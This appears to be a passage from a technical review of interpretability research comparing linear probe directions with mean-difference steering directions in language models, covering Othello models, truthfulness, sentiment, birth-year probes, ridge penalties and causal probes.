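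A more basic objection is that the model may encode only what it needs to predict legal moves. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which tested how models generalise from one board to another, found that they often recover only enough of the board to determine those moves. The high probe accuracy on all 64 squares is some evidence that Li and colleagues' model encodes more than this, but it doesn't show that the model uses every square on every turn.

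The training data matter too. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues on a model trained on championship games, which may predict a move after one sequence but reject it after another that leads to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small share of the model's moves with other legal ones, it mostly went on to produce invalid games. The model trained on random games didn't have this problem. Li and colleagues had earlier found a similar difference with nonlinear probes, whose lowest error was 9.4 per cent on their championship model and 1.7 per cent on the model trained on random games.

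Cao and colleagues found that the model trained on random games largely follows the rules, but that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58. (The error rate of 0.01 per cent counts only the most probable move.)

Other results support a linear encoding of the board beyond the original model:

- Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, shifted smaller and larger Othello models along linear directions. The shifts affected the predicted moves only at certain layers, about halfway through the model.
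- Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that they all learn the layout of the board.
- Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained models on several variants of the rules, and linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were accurate for each variant.

The separate directions for each square may come from a simpler structure. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that has one vector for each square, one for each state of a square, and a shared matrix that combines them. They recovered the ordinary linear probes from these parts, and the geometry of the parts reflects the layout of the board. If nearby squares have similar vectors, their probe directions will tend to overlap, which might be why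 Baldwin's shift on A1 also changed B2.

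## Truthfulness and sentiment: the best probe and the best steering direction compared

In the Othello model, shifts along linear probe directions worked well once the probes were trained on the right labels. For the truth of a statement or the sentiment of a review, an accurate probe can still give a poor direction, because the probe may put much of its weight on coordinates that only cancel noise. Several studies have compared probe directions with the difference between class means in the same language model. In these studies, the shifts are called steering because they aim to control the output.

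### Early comparisons on true and false statements

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested both directions on LLaMA-7B with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each attention layer has several heads, and every head adds its own vector to the residual stream. The researchers trained a linear probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and the best probe was right 83.3 per cent of the time. They then shifted the outputs of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes while the model generated its answers. They shifted each output by α standard deviations, measured along the direction, and searched for the best α for each direction separately.

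| Direction | α | True and informative (%) | Change in predictions on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | – | 30.5 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| Probe direction | 15 | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3 | 0.27 |

The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". Steering with the mean difference raised the score by 11.8 percentage points, while the probe direction raised it by 4.3. Li and colleagues concluded that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. But the mean difference changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than four times as much as the probe direction did, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger intervention.

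*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simpler statements, such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and two larger models, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. Marks and Tegmark first swapped single hidden vectors between prompts with a true and a false statement to see which ones affected the model's verdict. They found that the vectors at the end of the statement did, and applied their shifts there. The test prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and a third for the model to label. All the test statements were about the meaning of Spanish words, while the directions came from other kinds of text.

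In the next table, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

| Source of the direction | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities, with and without "not" | Logistic probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
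| | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Statements that one number is larger than another | Logistic probe | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Non-factual text with a likely or unlikely last word | Logistic probe | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The probes trained on true and false statements were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements, but the mean difference had a much larger effect in the 13B model. The gap was smaller in the 70B model, where the logistic probe sometimes did slightly better. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, reproduced the strongest mean-difference result with effects of 0.88 and 0.98, compared with the original 0.85 and 0.97.

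Part of the gap comes from how Marks and Tegmark scaled the shifts. They made each shift just long enough for its probe to give the average false statement the same score as the average true one. For the mean difference, that shift is Δμ itself, while for a logistic probe it is the projection of Δμ onto w, which is shorter. If the angle between w and Δμ is 60 degrees, the shift is half as long as Δμ, and only half of that length points along Δμ, so the vector moves a quarter of the way along Δμ toward the other class's average.

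The last two rows of the table show that a strong effect doesn't establish what a direction encodes. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text detected truth poorly, and did worse than chance on some datasets. Shifting hidden vectors by the mean difference between the two kinds of text still changed many of the model's verdicts. In the Spanish statements, truth and the probability of the text correlate at 0.95, so the shift may have made false statements look like probable text.

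A model could plausibly use an encoding of truth to predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. In such text, the truth of earlier statements helps to predict later ones, and the model learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly.

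EleutherAI, a research group, argues on theoretical grounds that the mean difference succeeds because edits along this direction are worst-case optimal, meaning that they are the best choice in the least favourable case. But in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), the mean difference had the lowest success rate of the directions tested across 48 combinations of model and dataset, below that of a trained linear classifier. That study measured success differently, so its results don't directly contradict those of Marks and Tegmark.

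The 2025 benchmark AxBench extends the comparison to a wide range of concepts in two Gemma-2 models. According to *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), the mean difference was the best detector on AxBench, but prompting controlled the model's output better than any shift of the hidden vectors. Sadeghi and Becker cite the benchmark as evidence that a trained probe and the mean difference can detect a concept equally well but differ in steering.

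Sparse autoencoder features did worse than the mean difference on both tasks. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later brought these features close to the benchmark's fine-tuning baseline by using labelled data to choose among them. A poor steering result can therefore come from a poor choice among the available directions.

### A range of directions between the two

In a study from November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker looked for the best direction for each task along a continuous path:

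w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

The path runs from a discriminant probe at small λ to the mean difference at large λ. Σ is again the within-class covariance, and λ is in units of τ, the average variance of a coordinate within a class.

The earlier example with two correlated coordinates shows the trade-off. There τ is 1 and the mean difference is (2, 0).

| λ | Direction | Angle to the mean difference | Accuracy as a probe (%) |
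|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 95 |
| τ | (2, −0.8) | 22° | 92 |
| 10τ | (11, −0.8) | 4° | 86 |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 0° | 84 |

The probe is most accurate at λ = 0 here because we know Σ exactly. In a language model, researchers can only estimate Σ, and a moderate λ makes the probe more accurate by limiting the effect of estimation errors.

### Why an equal side effect is fairer than an equal length

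If two shifts have the same length, one may disturb the model much more than the other, and its larger effect on truthfulness may come from that disturbance. Sadeghi and Becker therefore adjusted the length of each shift until it had the same side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They measured this side effect as

K = average over the sentences of Σᵥ p₀(v) ln(p₀(v)/p₁(v))

Here p₀(v) and p₁(v) are the probabilities that the next token is v without and with the shift, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predictions don't change. Its fixed values were between 0.0013 and 0.0028, depending on the model and property. For comparison, changing the probabilities of two equally likely words to 53 and 47 per cent gives a K of about 0.0018, so the shifts changed the predictions only slightly.

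The directions near the probe end could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as the mean difference and still have the same side effect, so comparing them at equal length would have put the probes at a disadvantage.

The same idea applies to the result from *Inference-Time Intervention*. For small shifts, K grows with the square of the length, so lowering the mean difference's K from 0.27 to 0.06, the value for the probe direction, would require shrinking its step to about 47 per cent of its original length. If the gain shrank in proportion to the step, it would fall from 11.8 to about 5.6 points, compared with 4.3 for the probe direction. This rough estimate suggests that much of the mean difference's original advantage came from a larger disturbance.

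Disturbance alone can't explain every success of the mean difference. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared the mean difference with control directions that changed unrelated predictions by the same amount. The mean difference moved behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while the controls averaged close to zero.

K covers only the next token after neutral sentences, so two shifts with the same K could still do different amounts of damage to answers about truth or to a longer text.

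### Where probing and steering work best

Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer slightly before the middle. For truthfulness, they used 5,882 true and false answers to the TruthfulQA questions, and measured how much a shift increased the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most probable false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. The model read the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and they measured how much more likely the shift made words such as "great" relative to words such as "terrible". They computed the directions from half of the questions or reviews and tested them on the rest.

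The table gives steering effects as a percentage of the mean difference's effect at the same K. The best λ was picked on one part of the test data and its effect measured on another, so that no direction was tested on the data used to choose it.

| Property and model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at the chosen λ | Chosen λ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
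| Truthfulness, Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 21 | 101 | 104 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 25 | 110 | 108 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 64 | 107 | 187 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 76 | 131 | 103 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79 | 156 | 131 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 100 | 127 | 99 |

In all six cases, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The best probes scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the mean difference and 50 per cent for chance. At λ = τ, where the truthfulness probes were near their highest accuracy, the shift had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of shifting along the mean difference.

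Sentiment behaves much more like truthfulness when the directions are computed from the same prompts that are steered. Sadeghi and Becker first computed them from the first 120 words of each review but applied the shifts to the shorter steering prompts. The best probe then steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction had 27 to 56 per cent more effect. When they computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, this gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31 per cent in Qwen. The effect at λ = τ also fell, to between 22 and 54 per cent of the mean difference's.

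To match the texts for truthfulness in Gemma, Sadeghi and Becker had to remove an instruction from the prompt, which cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19. The 187 per cent in the table mostly reflects this weaker baseline. Even the direction at λ = τ steered better than the mean difference under these conditions, so the mean difference isn't always the safer choice.

A sweep over ten layers in each model gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. The exception was truthfulness at a very early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. Neighbouring layers of one model are not independent tests, and the best ranges for probing and steering overlapped in four of the 59 cases, but the result clearly doesn't depend on a lucky choice of layer. The position of the best steering direction was less stable. For truthfulness, an intermediate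 direction clearly beat the mean difference at some layers but not at others.

For truthfulness in Llama, the choice of layer mattered much more for steering than for probing. Between layer 14 and layer 28, the probes' accuracy fell only from 96.0 to 93.7 per cent on the same measure. The mean difference's effect on the answers fell from 0.333 to 0.011, even though the permitted side effect was larger at layer 28.

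### Why the probe direction has less effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested a simple explanation, which is that the output responds only to the part of a shift that points along the mean difference. The expected effect, relative to that of the mean difference, is then

(length of the shift / length of the mean-difference shift) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. If cos θ is 0.25 and the side effect allows a shift 1.5 times as long, the expected effect is about 38 per cent.

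For truthfulness at λ = τ, the formula predicts effects of 38 per cent in Llama and 33 per cent in Qwen, but the measured effects were 21 and 25 per cent. At 10τ, the formula is almost exactly right for both models. It underestimates the effects in Gemma and the gains from intermediate directions for sentiment, so components of a shift that are perpendicular to the mean difference can also steer the model.

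*SteerCheck* (2026) provides similar evidence from 960 directions with equal side effects. Directions closer to the mean difference tended to have larger effects (correlation 0.785). Random directions nearly perpendicular to the mean difference still had 27 per cent of its effect on average, so an experiment needs random controls even when the side effects are equal.

Gemma's mean difference steered truthfulness well, even though as a probe it ranked a true answer above a false one only 59.6 per cent of the time. A hypothetical example shows how a poor probe can be a good steering direction. Suppose the class averages differ by 1 in one coordinate, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 within each class, and by 3 in an independent coordinate with a standard deviation of 30. The first coordinate alone ranks a pair correctly 99 per cent of the time. A probe along the mean difference gives the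 noisy second coordinate three times as much weight, so it ranks a pair correctly only 53 per cent of the time. Adding the mean difference still moves the first coordinate by the full distance between the class averages.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that adding certain vectors made models carry out a task even where their output layer, applied directly to the hidden vectors, couldn't decode the relevant information. In five of ten such cases, a nonlinear probe couldn't decode it either.

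### Changed answers, other models and trained probes

The effects on truthfulness and sentiment are changes in probability, which may be too small to flip an answer. Sadeghi and Becker counted changed answers in a separate test with 4,000 factual questions, in which the models could reply "I don't know". They computed directions from two groups of questions, those that a model never answered correctly in six attempts and those that it answered correctly at least once. They then shifted each model towards "unknown" and looked at wrong answers that it had rarely repeated.

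| Direction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Best probe | +32 | +28 | +18 |
| Random | +7 | +9 | +1 |

The figures are the percentage-point increase in the share of these questions that ended in an "I don't know". The probe direction was clearly weaker only in Llama. The gap between probing and steering therefore depends on the property and may hardly matter for some.

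Probes also transferred to other models more reliably than steering directions did. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' hidden vectors on neutral text and used them to transfer both kinds of direction. For truthfulness and sentiment, a transferred probe kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target model's above-chance performance. A transferred mean difference kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases this share was smaller than the probe's. The maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so they may have caused part of the loss.

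The study computes all its probe directions from a formula instead of training them. A trained logistic probe may have a different direction, because when there are fewer examples than coordinates, many directions can separate the training data perfectly, and which one the probe finds depends on the training procedure. Sadeghi and Becker therefore limit their conclusions to the directions given by the formula. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studies how a penalty on the weights changes which direction a trained probe finds.

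### Separate probes for reading and control

A trained probe's usefulness for steering also depends on the position in the text that its training vectors come from. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a chatbot interface that displays what the model has inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user change it. They trained two sets of logistic probes on simulated conversations with LLaMa2Chat-13B:

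- **Reading probes** used the vector at the end of an added sentence, "I think the gender of this user is", or its equivalent for another attribute.
- **Control probes** used the vector at the end of the user's last message, just before the chatbot replies.

To test control, Chen and colleagues asked 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two replies to each question, shifting the vectors towards one value, such as male, for one reply and towards a contrasting value, such as female, for the other. GPT-4 then had to match the replies to the values, which it could do correctly half the time by guessing. For both sets of probes, they shifted the vectors by the same distance in ten layers.

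| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy (%), reading probes | 98 | 94 | 96 | 97 |
| Reading accuracy (%), control probes | 96 | 91 | 93 | 95 |
| Successful control (%), reading probes | 90 | 80 | 87 | 93 |
| Successful control (%), control probes | 100 | 93 | 100 | 97 |

For every attribute, the reading probes were slightly more accurate but the control probes steered better. The success rates don't capture every difference in the replies. When a user asked about cars, shifting towards high status with the reading probe made the chatbot mention luxury brands but didn't change its greeting. With the control probe, the chatbot also became more formal and began "Good day to you, sir/madam!".

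The position probably matters because the model is preparing different outputs at each one. After "I think the gender of this user is", it is about to name a gender, so a probe can succeed by detecting the next word. At the end of a question about hair, the hidden vector has to carry whatever will shape the model's advice. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes benefited from the variety of requests in the conversations. They also started the shift at the position where they had trained the control probes. Hao and Linzen found a similar mismatch in BERT, where probes trained on subjects did not reverse the verb in the upper layers.

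Chen and colleagues offer a second explanation. In a plot of one layer, the reading probe's shift pushed the vectors outside their normal range, while the control probe's shift kept them within it. They also used the same shift distance for both sets of probes, which they had chosen in trials with other questions. A distance that suits the control probes may be too long for the reading probes, so comparing them at distances that cause equal side effects would have been fairer here too.

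When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot originally offered both direct and connecting flights. After a shift towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. GPT-4 judged only which reply suited which kind of user, so a false statement like this could still count as a success.

### What a weak effect along a probe direction implies

A property remains just as linearly decodable when a shift fails, because the shift tests only whether the model uses the property along that particular direction. In Llama, the direction at λ = τ separated true from false answers very well, but shifting along it had only about a fifth of the effect of shifting along the mean difference in the same layer. An experimenter who tried only the first direction might have wrongly concluded that Llama hardly uses its linear encoding of truth.

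A weak effect is stronger evidence against causal use if shifting along the mean difference also fails, provided the mean difference is computed at the position where the shift is applied and the side effect is large enough to matter. The failed shift from English to Spanish in SONAR was informative for this reason. At Llama's layer 28, shifting along the mean difference also had a weak effect, but this is evidence only about that layer, because the same kind of shift worked at layer 14.

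Even then, the model may need the information in a way that adding a fixed vector can't control. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, probes could detect language models' errors on medical tasks, but adding a fixed vector did not correct them. Erasing the linear information lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, and the damage was specific to the erased direction. The study concludes that the model's use of this information is entangled with the rest of the task, so a shift along the direction also changes other parts of the computation.

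## Birth years and fifty concepts: accurate probes that barely change the output

A failed shift is easiest to explain when researchers already know that another direction in the same hidden vector works, as they do for birth years in Llama 2. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama 2 models when well-known people were born and looked for directions in the vector of the person's name that predict the answer. They used partial least squares, a kind of regression that picks directions by their covariance with the target.

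Shifting the vectors along single directions changed the answers. Without a shift, the 13-billion-parameter model correctly gave 1902 as the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper. As the shift along one direction grew, the answer moved to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and 2012. Shifts the other way gave 1882 and 1880.

The shifts were not very specific. Shifts meant to change birth year also changed the model's answers about year of death, which is partly reasonable because people born later tend to die later. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rank correlation between the strength of a shift and the number the model gave was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for other properties.

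### Three ways to find a direction

In *Pretty Linear Liars* (November 2026), Emneby, Yocum and Allen use birth years in Llama-2-7B to find out why an accurate probe can give a useless direction. Their targets are continuous, so w·h + b estimates the value itself instead of separating two classes.

They took 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999 and gave the model prompts that end in "was born in 19", so the next digit is the decade. They probed the vector at the last token of the name in layer 8, which has 4,096 coordinates. To test a direction v of length 1, they gave one person's vector another person's coordinate along v:

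h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h) v

If the model uses v for birth years, the predicted decade should move to that of the second person, the source. The intervention error is the average squared difference between the predicted decade and the source's decade. The prediction is the average of the ten possible digits, weighted by their probabilities.

They compared three directions. The first comes from a probe trained only to minimise the squared prediction error. The second comes from a ridge probe, which is trained with an added penalty of λ‖w‖² for large weights. They fitted ridge probes with about a dozen values of λ and kept the one with the lowest intervention error.

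The third comes from distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. This method adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping two hidden vectors' coordinates along it changes the output as intended. It does not optimize how well the direction predicts the target. In its general form, the method learns a rotation, applies it to both vectors, swaps some of their coordinates and rotates the result back.

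We can see why the rotation matters in a small network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden vector is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the two hidden numbers sum to more than 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) become (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). If we try to change the first input from 0 to 1 by copying the first hidden number from the second vector into the first, we get (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the output stays "false". If we instead undo the rotation on both vectors, copy the first number and rotate again, we get (0.60, 1.28) and the output "true".

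### How directions that hardly vary dominate a probe

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see along the principal components of the hidden vectors. These are perpendicular directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated across the data, so we can work out the probe's weight on each one separately. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j along one component and fⱼ its target value, both shifted to have an average of zero. The best weight w minimises

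Σⱼ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of examples n gives

w = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n)

Without a penalty, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance. A coordinate that hardly varies needs a large weight to contribute anything to the prediction, but dividing by a small variance also magnifies accidental covariance. If a coordinate has standard deviation σ and is unrelated to the target, its covariance with the target in a sample of size n is still about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. Dividing by σ² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks.

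The table shows an invented example with 8,000 people and a target with a standard deviation of 1.

| Direction | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Weight, no penalty | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the birth year | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated to it | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, the unrelated direction gets more than four times the weight of the useful one, and a vector with 4,096 coordinates can have many unrelated directions. The penalty hardly changes the useful direction's weight but nearly eliminates the unrelated one's.

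### What the swaps did

The second test uses a toy transformer from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). Its training data come from an artificial process that moves at random among three hidden states and produces one of three letters at each step. Someone who sees only the letters can calculate the probability of each hidden state, and these three probabilities form the belief state. Shai and colleagues trained the transformer only to predict the next letter, and found that unpenalised linear regression recovers the belief state from the transformer's vectors.

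This network allows a strict test because the correct prediction for any belief state is known exactly. Emneby and colleagues fitted their probes on every possible sequence of one to eight letters. They then shifted the hidden vector by the smallest amount that makes the probe output a chosen belief state, and compared the network's next-letter probabilities with the correct ones.

| Network | Direction | Prediction error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction | Angle to the trained direction |
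|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | Trained on swaps | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |
| Toy transformer | Unpenalised probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | Trained on swaps | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |

In Llama, the unpenalised probe predicts birth years best, but its intervention error of 13.7 is the same as with no swap. The ridge probe predicts worse but roughly halves that error. In the toy transformer, the unpenalised probe is about 40 times as accurate as the ridge probe, but its intervention error is about 110 times as large.

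Emneby and colleagues calculated these figures on the same data they used to fit the probes, without a separate test set. When they held out a fifth of the Llama data, the unpenalised probe's prediction error was 0.05 on the training part and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's was 0.27 and 0.28. The unpenalised probe therefore predicts less accurately for new people, which an ordinary test of accuracy would have shown.

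The toy transformer result is more troubling because the unpenalised probe also predicted held-out sequences about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, yet shifts along the unpenalised probe's directions still had no effect. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5 per cent of that probe's squared weight. Variation that small may be little more than rounding error in the network's arithmetic.

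The failed swaps in Llama were also very short. Judging by the variances, two people typically differ by about 0.2 units along the unpenalised probe's direction, compared with 2.8 along the ridge probe's. A longer shift might have had some effect, but it would have produced coordinates that no real name has, and only 9 per cent of its length would have pointed along the trained direction. Emneby and colleagues also ran distributed alignment search within the 100 components with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe, and found no direction along which swaps changed the output.

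The success of the other two directions in Llama is less clear than it looks. If the predicted decades vary about as much as the true ones, always predicting the average decade would also halve the error. We therefore can't tell from the Llama figures alone whether the prediction follows the source person or merely loses the original birth year. In the toy transformer, the ridge probe's error was 99 per cent lower than the unpenalised probe's, a reduction too large for lost information to explain.

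The ridge probe gives almost no weight to Llama's first principal component, which has a variance of 25,570, because that component covaries little with birth year. The penalty therefore does not simply favour the directions that vary most. Too strong a penalty made the swaps less effective.

### Why the lesson carries over to two classes

A binary property is a target with only two values. If the labels are 0 and 1 and a share π of the examples has label 1, the covariance between h and the label is π(1 − π)Δμ, which points along the mean difference. A ridge probe fitted to these labels has the direction

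w ∝ (Σ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹Δμ

where Σ is again the within-class covariance. This is the family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker compared, and a ridge penalty moves the probe towards the mean difference, the end that steered better.

As the penalty approaches zero, the probe behaves much like the unpenalised birth-year probe. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, it keeps only the part of Δμ along which the sampled vectors don't vary within a class. But most probes used in practice are logistic, and Emneby and colleagues do not extend their theory to them.

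Researchers usually choose the penalty by accuracy. *RAPTOR* (2026) does this for logistic probes, then steers with their directions. But accuracy may barely differ between penalties. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which probes for a model's made-up statements, a ten-thousandfold change in the penalty setting altered the detection score by at most 0.8 per cent. Shifts of up to three standard deviations along the probe direction corrected none of the errors, though the study tried only one layer and one position. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on the output, but they have not yet tested this for logistic probes.

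### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shifting a hidden vector along the same direction can also change the output as intended for one sentence but not for another. To explain such differences, Shafran and Geva (2026) split the effect of a small shift into three factors in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*.

They choose a set of words that express a concept and call the vector that marks them r, with 1 for each of these words and 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. Let P be the total probability of the marked words. The matrix J describes how the model's score for each word responds to small changes in h, so Jv lists the changes in score caused by a small shift v. The change in P is then approximately

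ΔP ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight every word by its current probability.

- Capacity, σ(Jv), measures how sensitive the output is to the direction. It is zero if the shift raises all scores equally, since the probabilities then stay the same.
- Responsiveness, σ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)). It is greatest when the concept words have a total probability of one half, and close to zero when the context makes them nearly impossible or nearly certain.
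- Alignment, corr(r, Jv), runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the shift favours the concept words and negative if it favours other words.

In an earlier example, "is", "are" and "were" had probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and sensitivities of 0, 2 and 3. If the concept is "plural" and covers "are" and "were", the capacity is 0.64, the responsiveness 0.30 and the alignment 0.99. Their product is 0.19, so a shift of strength 0.1 should raise the probability of a plural verb from 10 to about 11.9 per cent, close to the exact result of 12.1 per cent. If both plural words were a thousand times less likely, the same shift would add only about 0.002 percentage points.

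The formula is a mathematical identity for very small shifts, so the experiments matter mainly for longer ones. Shafran and Geva tested mean-difference directions for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured capacity, responsiveness and alignment in 16,000 passages of web text and compared the highest and lowest quarters of cases on each factor. When only capacity was low, the shift raised the probability of the concept words 84 per cent less than when all three factors were high. Low responsiveness reduced the effect by 95 per cent, and low alignment could make the concept less likely than it was without the shift.

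The result for responsiveness depends partly on the choice of measure. Raising a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 makes it ten times as likely but counts for almost nothing. But other results suggest that the context also limits what a shift can do. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the added probability went to words already among the top 2.5 per cent. The pattern was the same for random directions.

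The direction that best promotes a concept also varies with the context. When Shafran and Geva calculated it separately for different texts, the directions for the same concept had a cosine similarity below 0.2 in most of the models. A direction taken from one text kept at most 40 per cent of its alignment in another, and less than 10 per cent in early layers. A fixed vector is therefore a compromise between many contexts.

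Position matters for the same reason. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the output was most sensitive to shifts at the last token, but a shift towards "green" had an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". According to the formula, shifting at the earlier word raises the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as shifting at the last token. Shafran and Geva also used the product of the factors to choose a quarter of the positions for steering. This beat a random choice in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44 per cent on average.

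### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

The output is sensitive to few directions. By a standard measure of effective dimension, the median number per model ranged from 23 to 47, about 1 per cent of the coordinates. Ordinary probe directions had 38 per cent more capacity than random ones, and mean-difference directions had 26 per cent more than the probe directions.

Shafran and Geva therefore introduced causal probes. For each concept and layer, they calculated the average sensitivity of the next few output positions and kept the 128 most sensitive directions. They then trained a logistic probe using only these directions. Its median accuracy in detecting the concept was 90.4 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent for an ordinary probe.

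An automatic judge rated the steered text for fluency and for how clearly it expressed the concept, and the two ratings were combined into one score. The median improvement over ordinary probes was 118 per cent in Gemma, 57 in Qwen, 23 in Mistral and 17 in Llama, and most of it came from clearer expression of the concept. An ordinary probe therefore puts weight on directions that help it detect a concept but hardly influence the output.

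Causal probes are less impressive as a practical method because they often steered only about as well as the mean difference, which is much easier to compute. They have the same aim as the ridge penalty, but the penalty removes directions that hardly vary in the data, while a causal probe leaves out directions that hardly affect the later layers. Neither study tested the other's method.

### Paper losses and realised losses

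A shift can fail even when the probe isn't overfitted. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) used a mean difference in Gemma 3 4B to separate paper gains and losses, which are still open, from realised ones, where the money has changed hands. People take more risks after a paper loss than after a realised one, and Walsh and Barkett wanted to know whether shifting between the two would change the model's bets.

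They computed the direction at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts. In 91 per cent of 756 new pairs, the realised version had the higher coordinate along this direction. The figure was 81 per cent for the casino and investment prompts used to test behaviour, in which the model had to choose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5.

| Strength (positive means towards "realised") | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk level | Median change in both |
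|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.09 | 0 |
| +50 | +7.2 | +0.01 | 0 |
| +75 | +8.2 | −0.03 | 0 |
| +100 | +15.2 | −0.05 | 0 |
| +150 | +12.8 | −0.08 | 0 |

The typical answer did not change, and the mean wager rose slightly whether the shift was positive or negative. Walsh and Barkett argue that even a shift that was too weak would have produced opposite changes for opposite signs. Their argument isn't convincing, because noise could hide a very weak effect and they report no margins of error. Shifts at other layers or at more than the last token might also have worked better.

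A more likely explanation is that Gemma doesn't use the distinction between paper and realised losses when it chooses a wager. After controlling for the subject and size of the gain or loss, Walsh and Barkett found no reliable link between a prompt's coordinate along the direction and the wager. If so, even a perfect shift from one kind of loss to the other shouldn't change the wager.

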